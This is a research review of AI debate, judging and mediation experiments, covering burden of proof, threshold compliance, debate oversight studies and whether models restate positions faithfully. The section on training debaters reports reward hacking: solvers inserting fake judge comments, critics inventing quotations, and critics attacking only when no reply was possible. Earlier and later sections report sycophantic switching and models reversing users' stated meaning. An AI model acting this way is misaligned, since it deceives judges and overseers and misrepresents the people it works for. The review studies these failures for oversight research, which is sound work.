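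One of Suttle and Lillis's follow-up experiments bears indirectly on the burden of proof. Courts normally leave a ruling in place unless the challenger gives a good reason to change it. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case without hearing arguments, then showed it an argument for the side it had ruled against. In half of these trials, the conversation also included the model's first ruling, which should have made the model more reluctant to switch. GPT-5.1 on its low reasoning setting did switch less often, in 6% of trials with the ruling shown and 19% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, switched more often, in 55% of trials with the ruling shown and 11% without it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this increase to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

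Models can follow a clearly stated legal rule. In *Judge AI* (2026), a GPT model deciding whether to affirm criminal convictions followed precedent and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic. But the experiment varied the precedent, not the amount of evidence. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that a system for civil cases must recognise when a fact is unproven and then rule against whoever had to prove it. Models might be able to follow precedent without being able to do this, or the reverse.

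### Do models obey a stated threshold?

No published experiment seems to have changed only the stated burden or standard of proof in a dispute to see whether a model's verdict changes. The closest evidence comes from question answering, where researchers tell a model how sure it must be before it answers.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives a scoring rule that makes answering worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so the calculation is the same as for Ana's claim with losses of 4 and 1.

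Models follow such instructions unreliably:

- In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B hardly ever declined to answer until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings of the instruction, and with 13 of them the model declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.
- GPT-4o erred the other way in an experiment that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes. It declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, which would be right only if it was less than 10% sure of nearly half its answers.
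- In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty for mistakes rose, and their average scores fell below zero. A reminder to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Telling a model how often "yes" is the right answer works a little better. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models that had not yet had post-training (the training that makes them follow instructions) moved in the right direction, but by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. After post-training, five of six model families moved too far.

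It may help to separate estimating the probability from applying the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites one experiment in which models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and weighed the stakes in separate steps, and another in which scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence afterwards. A debate judge could likewise report only a probability and leave a program to apply the burden of proof. The program would use the intended threshold, but the verdict could still be wrong if the probability was inaccurate.

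Declining to answer also differs from a default verdict, because nobody loses when a model declines. But a model that declines too readily can still do harm. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a hearing with several roles declined to decide 132 of 300 claims, including 63 that a single model acting as judge had got right.

### Proof standards and defeasible reasoning

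The Carneades model requires a standard of proof for every statement, and in *CAF-Gen*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had a language model choose these standards. They started with 402 persuasive essays in which people had marked the claims, the premises and the links between them. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each statement a standard, such as "scintilla of evidence" or "beyond reasonable doubt", and sorted the statements into types such as ordinary premises and exceptions. A second copy criticised the result, and the first revised it for up to five rounds. The second copy accepted 35% of the annotated essays on first review and 91% by the end of the process.

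These figures don't show that the standards were right. Complaints about wrong proof standards made up 9.4% of the reviewer's comments, but the reviewer was the same model, and nobody had a correct set of standards to compare with. Baba and Chudziak could check only whether the original graph survived. Nearly all of it did, though about a third of the links in the new graphs weren't in the originals. It isn't clear that a correct set of standards could exist for these essays, because the standard depends on what is at stake in a decision, and a student's essay on school uniforms leads to no decision.

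The problems in *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) do have right answers, because each is a formal set of premises, rules and preferences from which a program computes which claims survive. They test defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. In the twelve tasks, models have to find where support for a claim fails, identify which claims change status after an update, or add something that rescues a claim under attack. Rescuing a claim resembles meeting a tactical burden.

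DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fully solved 45% of the 1,440 problems. It solved 58% on the five structurally simplest levels and 35% on the five most complex. Models had more trouble when an argument was only as strong as its weakest step. Qwen3.5 27B solved 29% of those problems, compared with 50% when only the last uncertain step counted. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on new problems from 20% to 53%.

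In most of ArgGYM's tasks, if two equally strong arguments contradict each other and nothing else breaks the tie, neither conclusion is justified. But no task assigns a burden of proof to one side, so a model could solve them all without deciding who loses a tie. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) shows how to assign one. In its medical example, a doctor has to prove that she was not negligent, and because her argument isn't convincing, her negligence counts as established in the paper's model. A benchmark could present the same arguments twice, first with the burden on the doctor and then on the patient, and compute the correct verdict for each case.

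### Who loses when the judge is in doubt

Researchers who use models as judges have chosen opposite defaults for similar tasks. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, tells its verifier to "bias toward rejection in case of doubt". *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts a mathematical answer as correct unless a critic shows a specific error in it.

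The theory of AI debate predicts that the first default will reject sound proofs that are hard to follow, and that the second will accept obfuscated arguments whose flaw nobody can find. Marro and colleagues reduce the second problem by also letting a critic win if it shows that an answer leaves out steps needed to check it. They drop any case that the judges can't resolve, which is reasonable for ranking models but removes the cases where a default verdict would matter most.

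Other prompts don't cover cases where the judge is in doubt. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve mathematics problems as "Alice" and attack the solutions as "Bob". The judge's prompt protects the original claim well because the verdict depends only on Alice's first answer. It also puts one burden of proof on Alice, whose solution counts as incorrect if she relies on an advanced theorem without proving it. But it has no rule for a judge who can't tell whether Bob's objection is sound, and in early trials without a word limit, Bob won almost every time.

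*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) lets its judge call an exchange "unresolved" so that it doesn't have to guess. Someone still has to decide what an unresolved exchange means for the claim.

### Points that nobody answers

A debater may leave a point unanswered because it is right, because it is irrelevant, or because there is no time. In competitive debate, silence often counts as a concession, but it need not elsewhere. For example, the prosecution must still prove its case when the accused says nothing.

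Prasad and Nguyen gave their debaters and judges different rules for dropped arguments. They told debaters, "Dropped arguments are considered conceded." They told judges to assess a dropped argument first "as if it had not been dropped" and then to ask how much the silence weakens the other side. A weak argument that the opponent overlooks therefore succeeds under the debaters' rule but is still weak under the judges' rule.

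The judge's rule seems better for long debates. A debater that answers 90% of its opponent's points will miss about one in a debate of ten points and about ten in a debate of a hundred. A rule that treated each missed point as a concession would reward whoever made the most points. Conceding a point also doesn't make it relevant, so Ana gains nothing from Ben's silence about cyclists.

Prasad and Nguyen's judges also had to hold both sides to the same standard of proof and name a winner, with no ties. A judge who finds the two cases equally good can only follow these instructions by choosing arbitrarily. The side opposing the motion won 43 of the 60 debates. Prasad and Nguyen call this unexplained and don't rely on the verdicts. The opposition may have benefited from speaking last in every round, since GPT-4 favoured the final speech when Liang and colleagues had it judge university debates.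 The judges may also have put the burden of proof on the side supporting the motion, despite their instructions, because all six motions proposed a change or a duty. Having the opposition speak first in half the debates would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Keeping hold of a burden

No published study seems to test whether a model can track a burden of proof through a long dialogue. Suttle and Lillis's judges read only one argument from each side. The threshold experiments use separate questions, and ArgGYM's problems have no speakers. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) simulates jurors with different backgrounds and finds that early impressions persist, but its trial consists only of a speech by the defendant, with no jury discussion.

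None of these judges faces a speaker who tries to shift the burden of proof halfway through a debate. Models can do this. When *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) steered a model towards this style of argument, the model generated the claim that its opponent must show that unequal parental responsibilities do no harm.

Ana does something milder at turn 7. She presents her claim as needing no defence by saying that "nobody can deny" that the buses are quicker.

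## What judges do with debates in oversight experiments

Most experiments on AI debate give the debaters little room to drift from the original question. The organizers assign each debater a fixed answer to a written question, allow a few short rounds, and show the judge the question throughout. A debater can still change the subject, but the judge can't end up ruling on a different question, because the only verdicts available are the two original answers. The burden of proof also matters less, because one answer is right and the judge has no reason beforehand to think either debater is more likely to have it. A judge who is evenly divided at the end can only guess.

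### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. The judge read the question first, said how likely each answer was, and could question the debaters or place burdens on them between rounds. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They ended the debates after 2.7 rounds on average.

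The researchers also classified what went wrong in the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 21%, the honest debater didn't respond to the other side, and in 17% the judge misread the question. Only 4% were hard for an attentive judge to follow. The percentages imply about 24 wrong verdicts, so each category contains only a few cases. This is still the closest these experiments come to counting tracking errors, though a judge can miss an argument without forgetting what the dispute is about.

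In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated each other over three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancy, while model judges were right 76% and 54% of the time. Model judges tended to favour the debater in a particular place in the transcript, so the researchers ran each judgement twice, swapping the debaters' order.

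In these two studies, the debaters knew something that the judge didn't. Zachary Kenton and others (2024) also tried debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone in that setting.

### When the critic may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also lets the judge see everything but drops the opposing answers. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a puzzle about patterns in grids. Another copy of it, the critic, decides whether to agree with the solution or object. The two then exchange speeches for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution alone.

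This judge needs a default verdict because it has to accept or reject a single claim. The proposers were right 60% to 74% of the time, so accuracy alone would be misleading. The table gives each judge's mistakes after consultancy and after debate, calculated from the published error rates, along with Youden's *J*.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | *J* |
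|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% | 0.34 → 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% | 0.26 → 0.52 |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% | 0.46 → 0.46 |

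Debate helped the first three judges, mainly by getting them to reject wrong solutions. After hearing only the proposer, they had accepted between half and slightly over two-thirds of the wrong solutions.

The original article reported macro-F1 instead of *J*, with gains of 14 to 16 points for these three judges. Another debate researcher publicly asked whether the gains came from a bias in the measure. Macro-F1 tends to be higher for judges who say "correct" and "incorrect" about equally often. If half of all solutions are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 when accepting half of them but 0.40 when accepting nine in ten. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, so debate could look better merely by making them accept fewer.

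The team conceded this flaw in the measure and calculated its effect. With the larger Qwen models, the judge accepted 86% of solutions after consultancy and 79% after debate. Two random judges with those acceptance rates would differ by about 1 point of macro-F1, but the actual difference was 14 points. *J*, which is zero for any random judge, also rose clearly wherever debate had seemed to help. The result therefore holds despite the flaw. Debate didn't simply make the judges stricter either, since they didn't reject more correct solutions.

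The same critic also complained that a debater who is free to agree is more like an extra grader than an opponent. The study's team accepted that description of the format, which they had chosen on purpose. Their results are therefore weak evidence about debates in which one side must attack.

#### A burden of proof in the judge's instructions

The instructions for the programming tasks did assign a burden of proof. To reject a solution, the judge needed a specific input on which the program fails, and when in doubt it was to lean towards "correct". It was also told to trace the program through an example and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. Elasky and colleagues then removed all four instructions. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 after consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.85 after debate. The advantage of debate fell by about half, from 14.0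 points to 7.3.

They suggest that the clauses had pushed the judge to reject correct solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge had rejected very few correct solutions after consultancy. Eliminating those errors would have raised its score only to about 0.73. It must also have accepted fewer wrong solutions, as one would expect after dropping an instruction to lean towards "correct". The four clauses were removed together, so it's unclear which of them mattered. With gpt-oss, removing them made the judge worse in every format, partly because it returned more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

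#### Checking an objection or summarising it

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When the researchers replaced the Qwen judge with a model as large as the critic while keeping the original instructions, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. In the two pairings where they tried it, a second consultant defending its own solution did not work as well as a critic.

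The judge also had to check what the critic said. Claude Opus read a sample of the transcripts and labelled whether the judge had done its own checking. When the three judges that benefited reached a correct verdict after a debate, they had done their own checking in 91% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate, where it mostly summarised what the speakers had said. No person reviewed these labels, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

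One gpt-oss transcript comes close to a tracking failure. In the last speech, the critic pointed out that the proposer's program gives the wrong output when the input is zero. According to Elasky and colleagues, the judge instead answered a distorted version of an earlier objection and accepted the solution with 99% confidence. The judge's table had a row for zero, but there the judge credited the program with a special case that isn't in the code. The judge may therefore have lost track of which objection was still open, misread the program, or both.

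Judges had little to keep track of in most of these debates. For the three judges that benefited, the researchers cut every speech after the critic's first response, and 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same. Shorter debates take less computation, but the result also means that a judge could do about as well with only a solution and a single comment on it.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues again used fixed answers and compared human judges with model judges. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The 100 pairs of statements covered ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, and each judge answered before and after the debate. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed would probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt with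 exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among 80 people in the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group had started below 50%, and its 53 right answers out of 92 are not clearly better than guessing, or than the 39 out of 80 after consultancy. Two more groups read debates before discussing them. With those included, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% across 324 people, so ten points is a safer estimate of the gain than sixteen.

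The researchers had the models judge either from their existing knowledge or with a prompt that stated a general belief about the topic. That belief was true for half of the judgements and false for the rest. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | Accuracy with its own knowledge | Accuracy with a belief supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
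| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90%* | 52% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |

The article's title, that weaker models do not correct their judgements through debate, overstates the results in this table. When supplied with a belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained as much as people did, and GPT-4o gained seven points. The title fits the three small open models better, since debate did not significantly help any of them. Gemma 3 4B, using its own knowledge, fell from 72% to 48%.

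Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. The models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had little room to improve. Their errors came mostly from false beliefs that the prompt had given them. The prompt told them to answer from the assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction. People had no such instruction, so their results aren't directly comparable with the models'.

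#### Could the models have lost track?

Most of these results are unlikely to be due to judges losing track of the dispute, because the debates were only about 600 words long and their rules kept the claim fixed.

A judge that couldn't follow the debate should drift towards guessing, which would make it less accurate if it started with a true belief and more accurate if it started with a false one. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy instead rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. GPT-5.2's accuracy with a false belief also fell, from 17% to 6%. These judges seem to have used the debate to confirm what the prompt had told them.

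Gemma could be an exception, because its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. But no judge in the study was asked what was in dispute or which arguments were still unanswered, so the results can't settle the question even for Gemma.

Judges can also change a verdict for reasons that have little to do with the debate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict afterwards, the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. Research from October 2026 found that rhetorical manipulation can also shift human judges' verdicts.

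### Who speaks last

In the debates with Claude Opus 4.5, both sides wrote their speeches at the same time, partly because debaters who went second had tended to win in an earlier experiment. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions of opinion before a single judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one version, the second debater saw the first debater's argument before replying in each round. The second debater won more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings, all except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

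A judge who favours the second speaker isn't necessarily being careless, because that speaker's final argument goes unanswered, and under Prakken's rules one unanswered attack can decide a debate. But those rules also give the losing player another turn, which the first speaker here did not get.

The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the order made verdicts worse. It also can't separate the benefit of seeing the other side's argument first from the benefit of having the last word. Simultaneous speeches remove both advantages, since each side's final speech goes unanswered. The researchers can then print the speeches in either order to check for any remaining bias.

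### Training debaters to win

The debaters described so far had not been trained on their judges' decisions. In reinforcement learning, a model debates many times and training strengthens whatever the judge rewards, so the model can learn to exploit any weakness in how the judge follows a debate. In an early study, Samuel Arnesen and others (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves on questions about stories, and Carro and colleagues report that this made judges more accurate.

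Kenton and colleagues ran a larger test with their mathematics solver, Alice, and its critic, Bob. Both used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and Bob's was the rest.

When Alice trained without Bob, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When Alice trained with Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, but those answers would not be available for the tasks that debate is meant for.

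Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because without correct answers to check against, nobody would know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why debate kept the judge reliable. They had to limit Bob's critiques to 150 words, and they think that without a restriction like this, debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge.

Some of what Bob learned amounts to shifting the claim. It looked for ambiguities in the wording of a problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real, and argued that Alice had solved the wrong problem. This rarely won a majority of the votes. Bob also stopped conceding. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward trained it to attack them.

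When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, Bob went further, inventing quotations from Alice and falsely saying that Alice had misread the problem. The judge often believed this, even though Alice's solution was in the transcript. An invented quotation is an easy straw man to catch, since a text search would show that Alice never wrote it.

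When Alice was allowed to reply to Bob, accuracy returned almost to its level with the normal judge. Later speeches had made no difference in Elasky's experiment, but the critic there was free to agree and had not been trained to win. Extra turns may help more when an opponent has learned to misrepresent what the other side said, though they can also give that opponent more chances to do so. With the extra turn, Alice began using capital letters and making accusations against Bob.

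In a concurrent study by Wells and others (2026), the critic had the extra turn. Kenton and colleagues report that this critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, although the solutions still improved. In some runs, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct and then denounced it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. PERSUASIO would have counted the first speech as a concession and ended the debate. The judge in this study did not record concessions, and it rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on.

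### Why a right verdict isn't evidence of tracking

These experiments give fairly good evidence that an opponent can help a judge reach the right verdict. The benefit is clearest when the opponent knows something the judge doesn't, or when the opponent is better at spotting errors and the judge checks what it says. The experiments are much weaker evidence that the judge can keep track of a claim, because a judge can often get the answer right without doing so.

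In one part of Carro and colleagues' study, some people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. For example, a person might read about American policy on supersonic flight and then have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. These people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people who answered the question under debate. The samples were small, and the true difference could be more than ten points either way. But a general impression that supersonic airliners existed would be enough to answer both questions, and a reader could form it without noticing exactly what the debaters disagreed about.

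Judges can also work out the answer for themselves. In one of the grid puzzles, the critic raised an objection and then abandoned it. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, went back to the objection, tested it against the examples, and correctly rejected the solution. This was good judging, but a strict record of the debate might have prevented it by marking the objection as withdrawn.

A wrong verdict doesn't prove that the judge lost track of the claim. Elasky and colleagues had trouble with an older set of programming tasks, 57% of which had at least one flaw in the description or the tests. One task's description required a list with an entry for each day in a range, including the first and last days, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge agreed with them. The benchmark marked the verdict as wrong because its hidden test required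 nine.

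## Models that restate or mediate other people's positions

A judge can misread a debater and still reach the right verdict, but a mediator has less room for error because much of a mediator's work is restating what the parties think. Suppose a mediator joins Ana and Ben after turn 10 and says, "Ana thinks the bus lane works, and Ben thinks it made journeys longer." Ana claimed only that average times fell, and Ben never said they rose, so the mediator has given him a burden of proof he didn't take on. The mediator could more accurately say, "Ana says the lane cut average journey times. Ben isn't convinced, because her figures cover only one week." This version keeps their original question, and both could accept it as an account of what they think.

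Unlike a judge's verdict, a restatement has to be accepted by the person whose position it restates. Mediators still need some of a judge's skills. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) divides the mediation of online quarrels into two tasks. The model first identifies unfair claims and assesses whether arguments are relevant, then writes a message meant to calm the dispute. A model could do the first task well and still change someone's claim by paraphrasing it carelessly in the second.

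A mediator can also shift the burden of proof while stating the claim correctly. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, includes "viewpoint distortion", where a summary presents a speaker's claim as fact. The summary "The lane cut journey times, but Ben wants more data" repeats Ana's claim accurately but treats it as already proved. The scoring rules in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a study of models as discussion facilitators, penalise related mistakes. A message can score at most 2 for content if it is wrong about the discussion, and at most 3 if it takes sides or announces a decision the group hasn't made.

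### Restatements that reverse the meaning

A wrong restatement does the most harm when nobody corrects it. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes cases where a model changes the meaning of something already said and continues as if the new version were the original. In an invented example, a user says, "I absolutely do not want to get back into specs", and the model replies that the user wants to dig into the specs again.

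The real cases come from Bensen's work with language models over several months. In one, during a frustrating coding session, Bensen told the model that they would return to a software framework and unify it some day, but that today he needed to escape a loop. The model replied "Got it" and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen read this as turning a postponed commitment into something to avoid. In the other, after writing a document with a model, Bensen asked it whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology. The model answered that "you've been sneaking" it in, which made one author responsible for a joint decision.

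Speakers usually discover a misunderstanding from the reply and correct it at once. A model's inaccurate restatement is harder to correct because it looks like agreement. In formal dialogue terms, the model has changed the user's commitment store, the record of what the user is committed to, and under Mackenzie's rule that silence counts as consent, the change stands unless the user objects. If the user asks for a summary and starts a new session with it, the new session contains the false version without the user's original words.

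Bensen tested whether models could spot the reversal in the coding exchange. In 40 sessions, models from ten families read the exchange and assessed it as raters in a study of interaction quality. In 16 sessions the model said that something had gone wrong, but it gave other reasons, such as the lack of an actual plan. None identified the reversal unprompted. Bensen then asked increasingly specific questions:

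| Result of the questioning | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Found the two conflicting passages without a pointer to them | 11 |
| Found them only after a prompt pointed to the clauses | 21 |
| Never fully found them | 8 |

Claude Opus found the passages without being pointed to them in all three of its sessions, GPT-5.2 in three of four, and GPT-4o in none of nine. Newer models may do better once someone tells them to look, but there were too few sessions to establish that. The article also quotes a session in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on its first attempt, apparently from a separate set of ten web-chat sessions.

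The score of zero out of 40 may exaggerate the weakness, because "No 'later we'll unify'" could plausibly mean only that today's plan leaves unification out. Half of the models' first responses mentioned the postponed commitment, and those that also rated the exchange a success approved of setting it aside. Bensen was the user in the exchange, decided the right answer and scored every session alone, so some of the misses may be disagreements about what the model meant. The invented exchange about specs, where the reversal is plain, would have been a clearer test.

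The cases show that models can reverse what people say and what that looks like, but neither the cases nor the test can show how often it happens. Bensen chose clear examples and didn't count the accurate restatements around them. The 40 sessions tested whether models notice one error that somebody else selected, not how often they make such errors themselves. To estimate how often they do, researchers would need a random sample of restatements and people who weren't in the conversations to check them against the original words. Even a low rate could matter in long sessions. If a model restated people's positions 50 times per session and reversed one restatement in 500, about one session in ten would contain a reversal.

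### Measuring whether a position survives

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, provide a rate for a related problem. They gave a model a debate proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for a short argument expressing that stance. A second copy of the model then read the argument and chose the stance it expressed. If *Tᵢᵢ* is the probability that stance *i* comes back unchanged, the preservation rate for one proposition is

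(*T*₁₁ + *T*₂₂ + *T*₃₃ + *T*₄₄ + *T*₅₅) / 5.

With the standard prompts, none of the nine models averaged above 0.7 across the 112 propositions. Random guessing would score 0.2. The table shows how often three of the models preserved each stance.

| Original stance | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 59.9% | 67.4% |
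| Neutral | 70.3% | 80.0% | 67.5% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 16.8% | 64.2% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 90.3% | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4 preserved strong positions almost perfectly but lost most of the mild ones. Asking both copies to check their work, with a medium amount of reasoning, raised its overall preservation rate from 0.59 to 0.78. Even then, the most common change was from a mild stance to the strong one on the same side, which makes a speaker's position harder to defend. GPT-5.4 also sometimes reversed positions, such as by turning "agree" into "disagree" on the proposition that the use of AI should be abandoned.

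The preservation rate counts both kinds of change equally, but some of the milder ones may be reasonable, since a one-sided argument for a fuel tax gives few clues to whether its author agrees or agrees strongly. A small comparison with human readers, on a single proposition, suggests that both the writing and the reading cause drift. A mediator also has an advantage over these models because it starts from a person's own words, including any hedges, instead of a one-word label. The results therefore suggest that a mediator could misstate moderate positions, but they do not show how often it would.

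Summaries of many people's views can leave some people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on public opinions about ten questions. In a follow-up on two questions with 1,000 opinions each, people who thought their view differed from most Americans' were less well represented. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as much as 0.08 for the question about tariffs and about 0.02 for the one about AI. The gap between randomly chosen groups was at most 0.002.

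Those scores came from a small model trained on human ratings, and it agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of about 0.48). The raters had also read summaries of other people's opinions, so they might give a summary a low rating because nobody in the sample shared their view, even if it reported everyone in the sample correctly.

Automatic scores for summaries can miss errors about who said what. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) uses a toy debate to show that two common measures, BERTScore and ROUGE-2, penalise a paraphrase more than attributing a statement to the wrong speaker. A summary that swaps two speakers' names could therefore score higher than an accurate paraphrase. The paper proposes comparing each speaker's contribution only with the part of the summary about that speaker.

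### Satisfaction, agreement and faithfulness

Experiments with mediators have mostly measured whether people liked the process or reached agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in the UK wrote private opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A version of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model, drafted 16 possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule chose the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the machine wrote a revised one.

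This procedure looks for the statement that members will endorse, which may not be the most faithful one. "Everybody wants shorter journeys" might satisfy both Ana and Ben while leaving out everything they disagree about. The round of criticism gives some protection, because members can point out a misreading before the statement is final. They preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, revisions that used the criticisms ranked higher than revisions made without them, so the preference didn't come only from seeing a second version.

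Tessler and colleagues also had outside raters compare the machine's statements with those of human mediators. The raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

For the second measurement, the researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes". If the minority's opinions average 0 on this line and the majority's average 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The first statements gave the minority an average weight of 0.29, which matched its 29% share of members. After the criticisms, the average rose to 0.36. The measure shows which way a statement leans but not whether it states anyone's reasons accurately.

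Two studies tested newer models in live conversations. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide a donation budget among charities. The larger of its two experiments had 675 people do this without a facilitator and with two kinds of facilitator, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller arguing over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by GPT-4o. Some disputes had no mediator. In the others, the mediator was either an untrained person or GPT-5, with a smaller model deciding when GPT-5 should intervene.

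| Study | Satisfaction | Agreement | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | People preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time | Rose by about 8 points | No significant difference from human mediators in fairness of summary |
| Parisi and colleagues | People preferred having a facilitator | No significant change | Not measured |
| Hale and Gratch | Not reported | 53% of disputes settled with the AI, 42% with a person and 46% with nobody (not significant) | Not measured |

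In other studies, participants rate the summaries. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups rated model facilitators 0.59 points higher than human ones for summarising, on a five-point scale. The questionnaire in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) also includes a question on whether the model summarised well. These ratings are useful, but participants may overlook the errors Bensen describes because those errors look like agreement.

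People can also be wrong about what a facilitator did. Many of Parisi and colleagues' participants praised the facilitators for including everyone, but turns were no more evenly shared than in groups without a facilitator. The facilitators also seem to have affected how groups allocated money. Groups with a facilitator designed to summarise gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less than groups without one, and those with a facilitator designed to correct problems such as weak justification gave it 5.5 points less.

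Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them. If so, even an accurate restatement can bias a discussion. This explanation is only a possibility, because the analysis was exploratory and the larger shift occurred with the facilitator that wasn't designed mainly to summarise.

A mediator can change what a dispute is about as well as its outcome. The jersey dispute began as a factual disagreement about whether the seller had sent the wrong item or the buyer had misread the listing. The AI mediator proposed a trade, such as a refund in return for the jersey, at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Such proposals turn a persuasion dialogue into a negotiation. That may be what both sides need, but a seller who accepts the deal hasn't conceded that they sent the wrong jersey, and a mediator's summary shouldn't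 imply otherwise.

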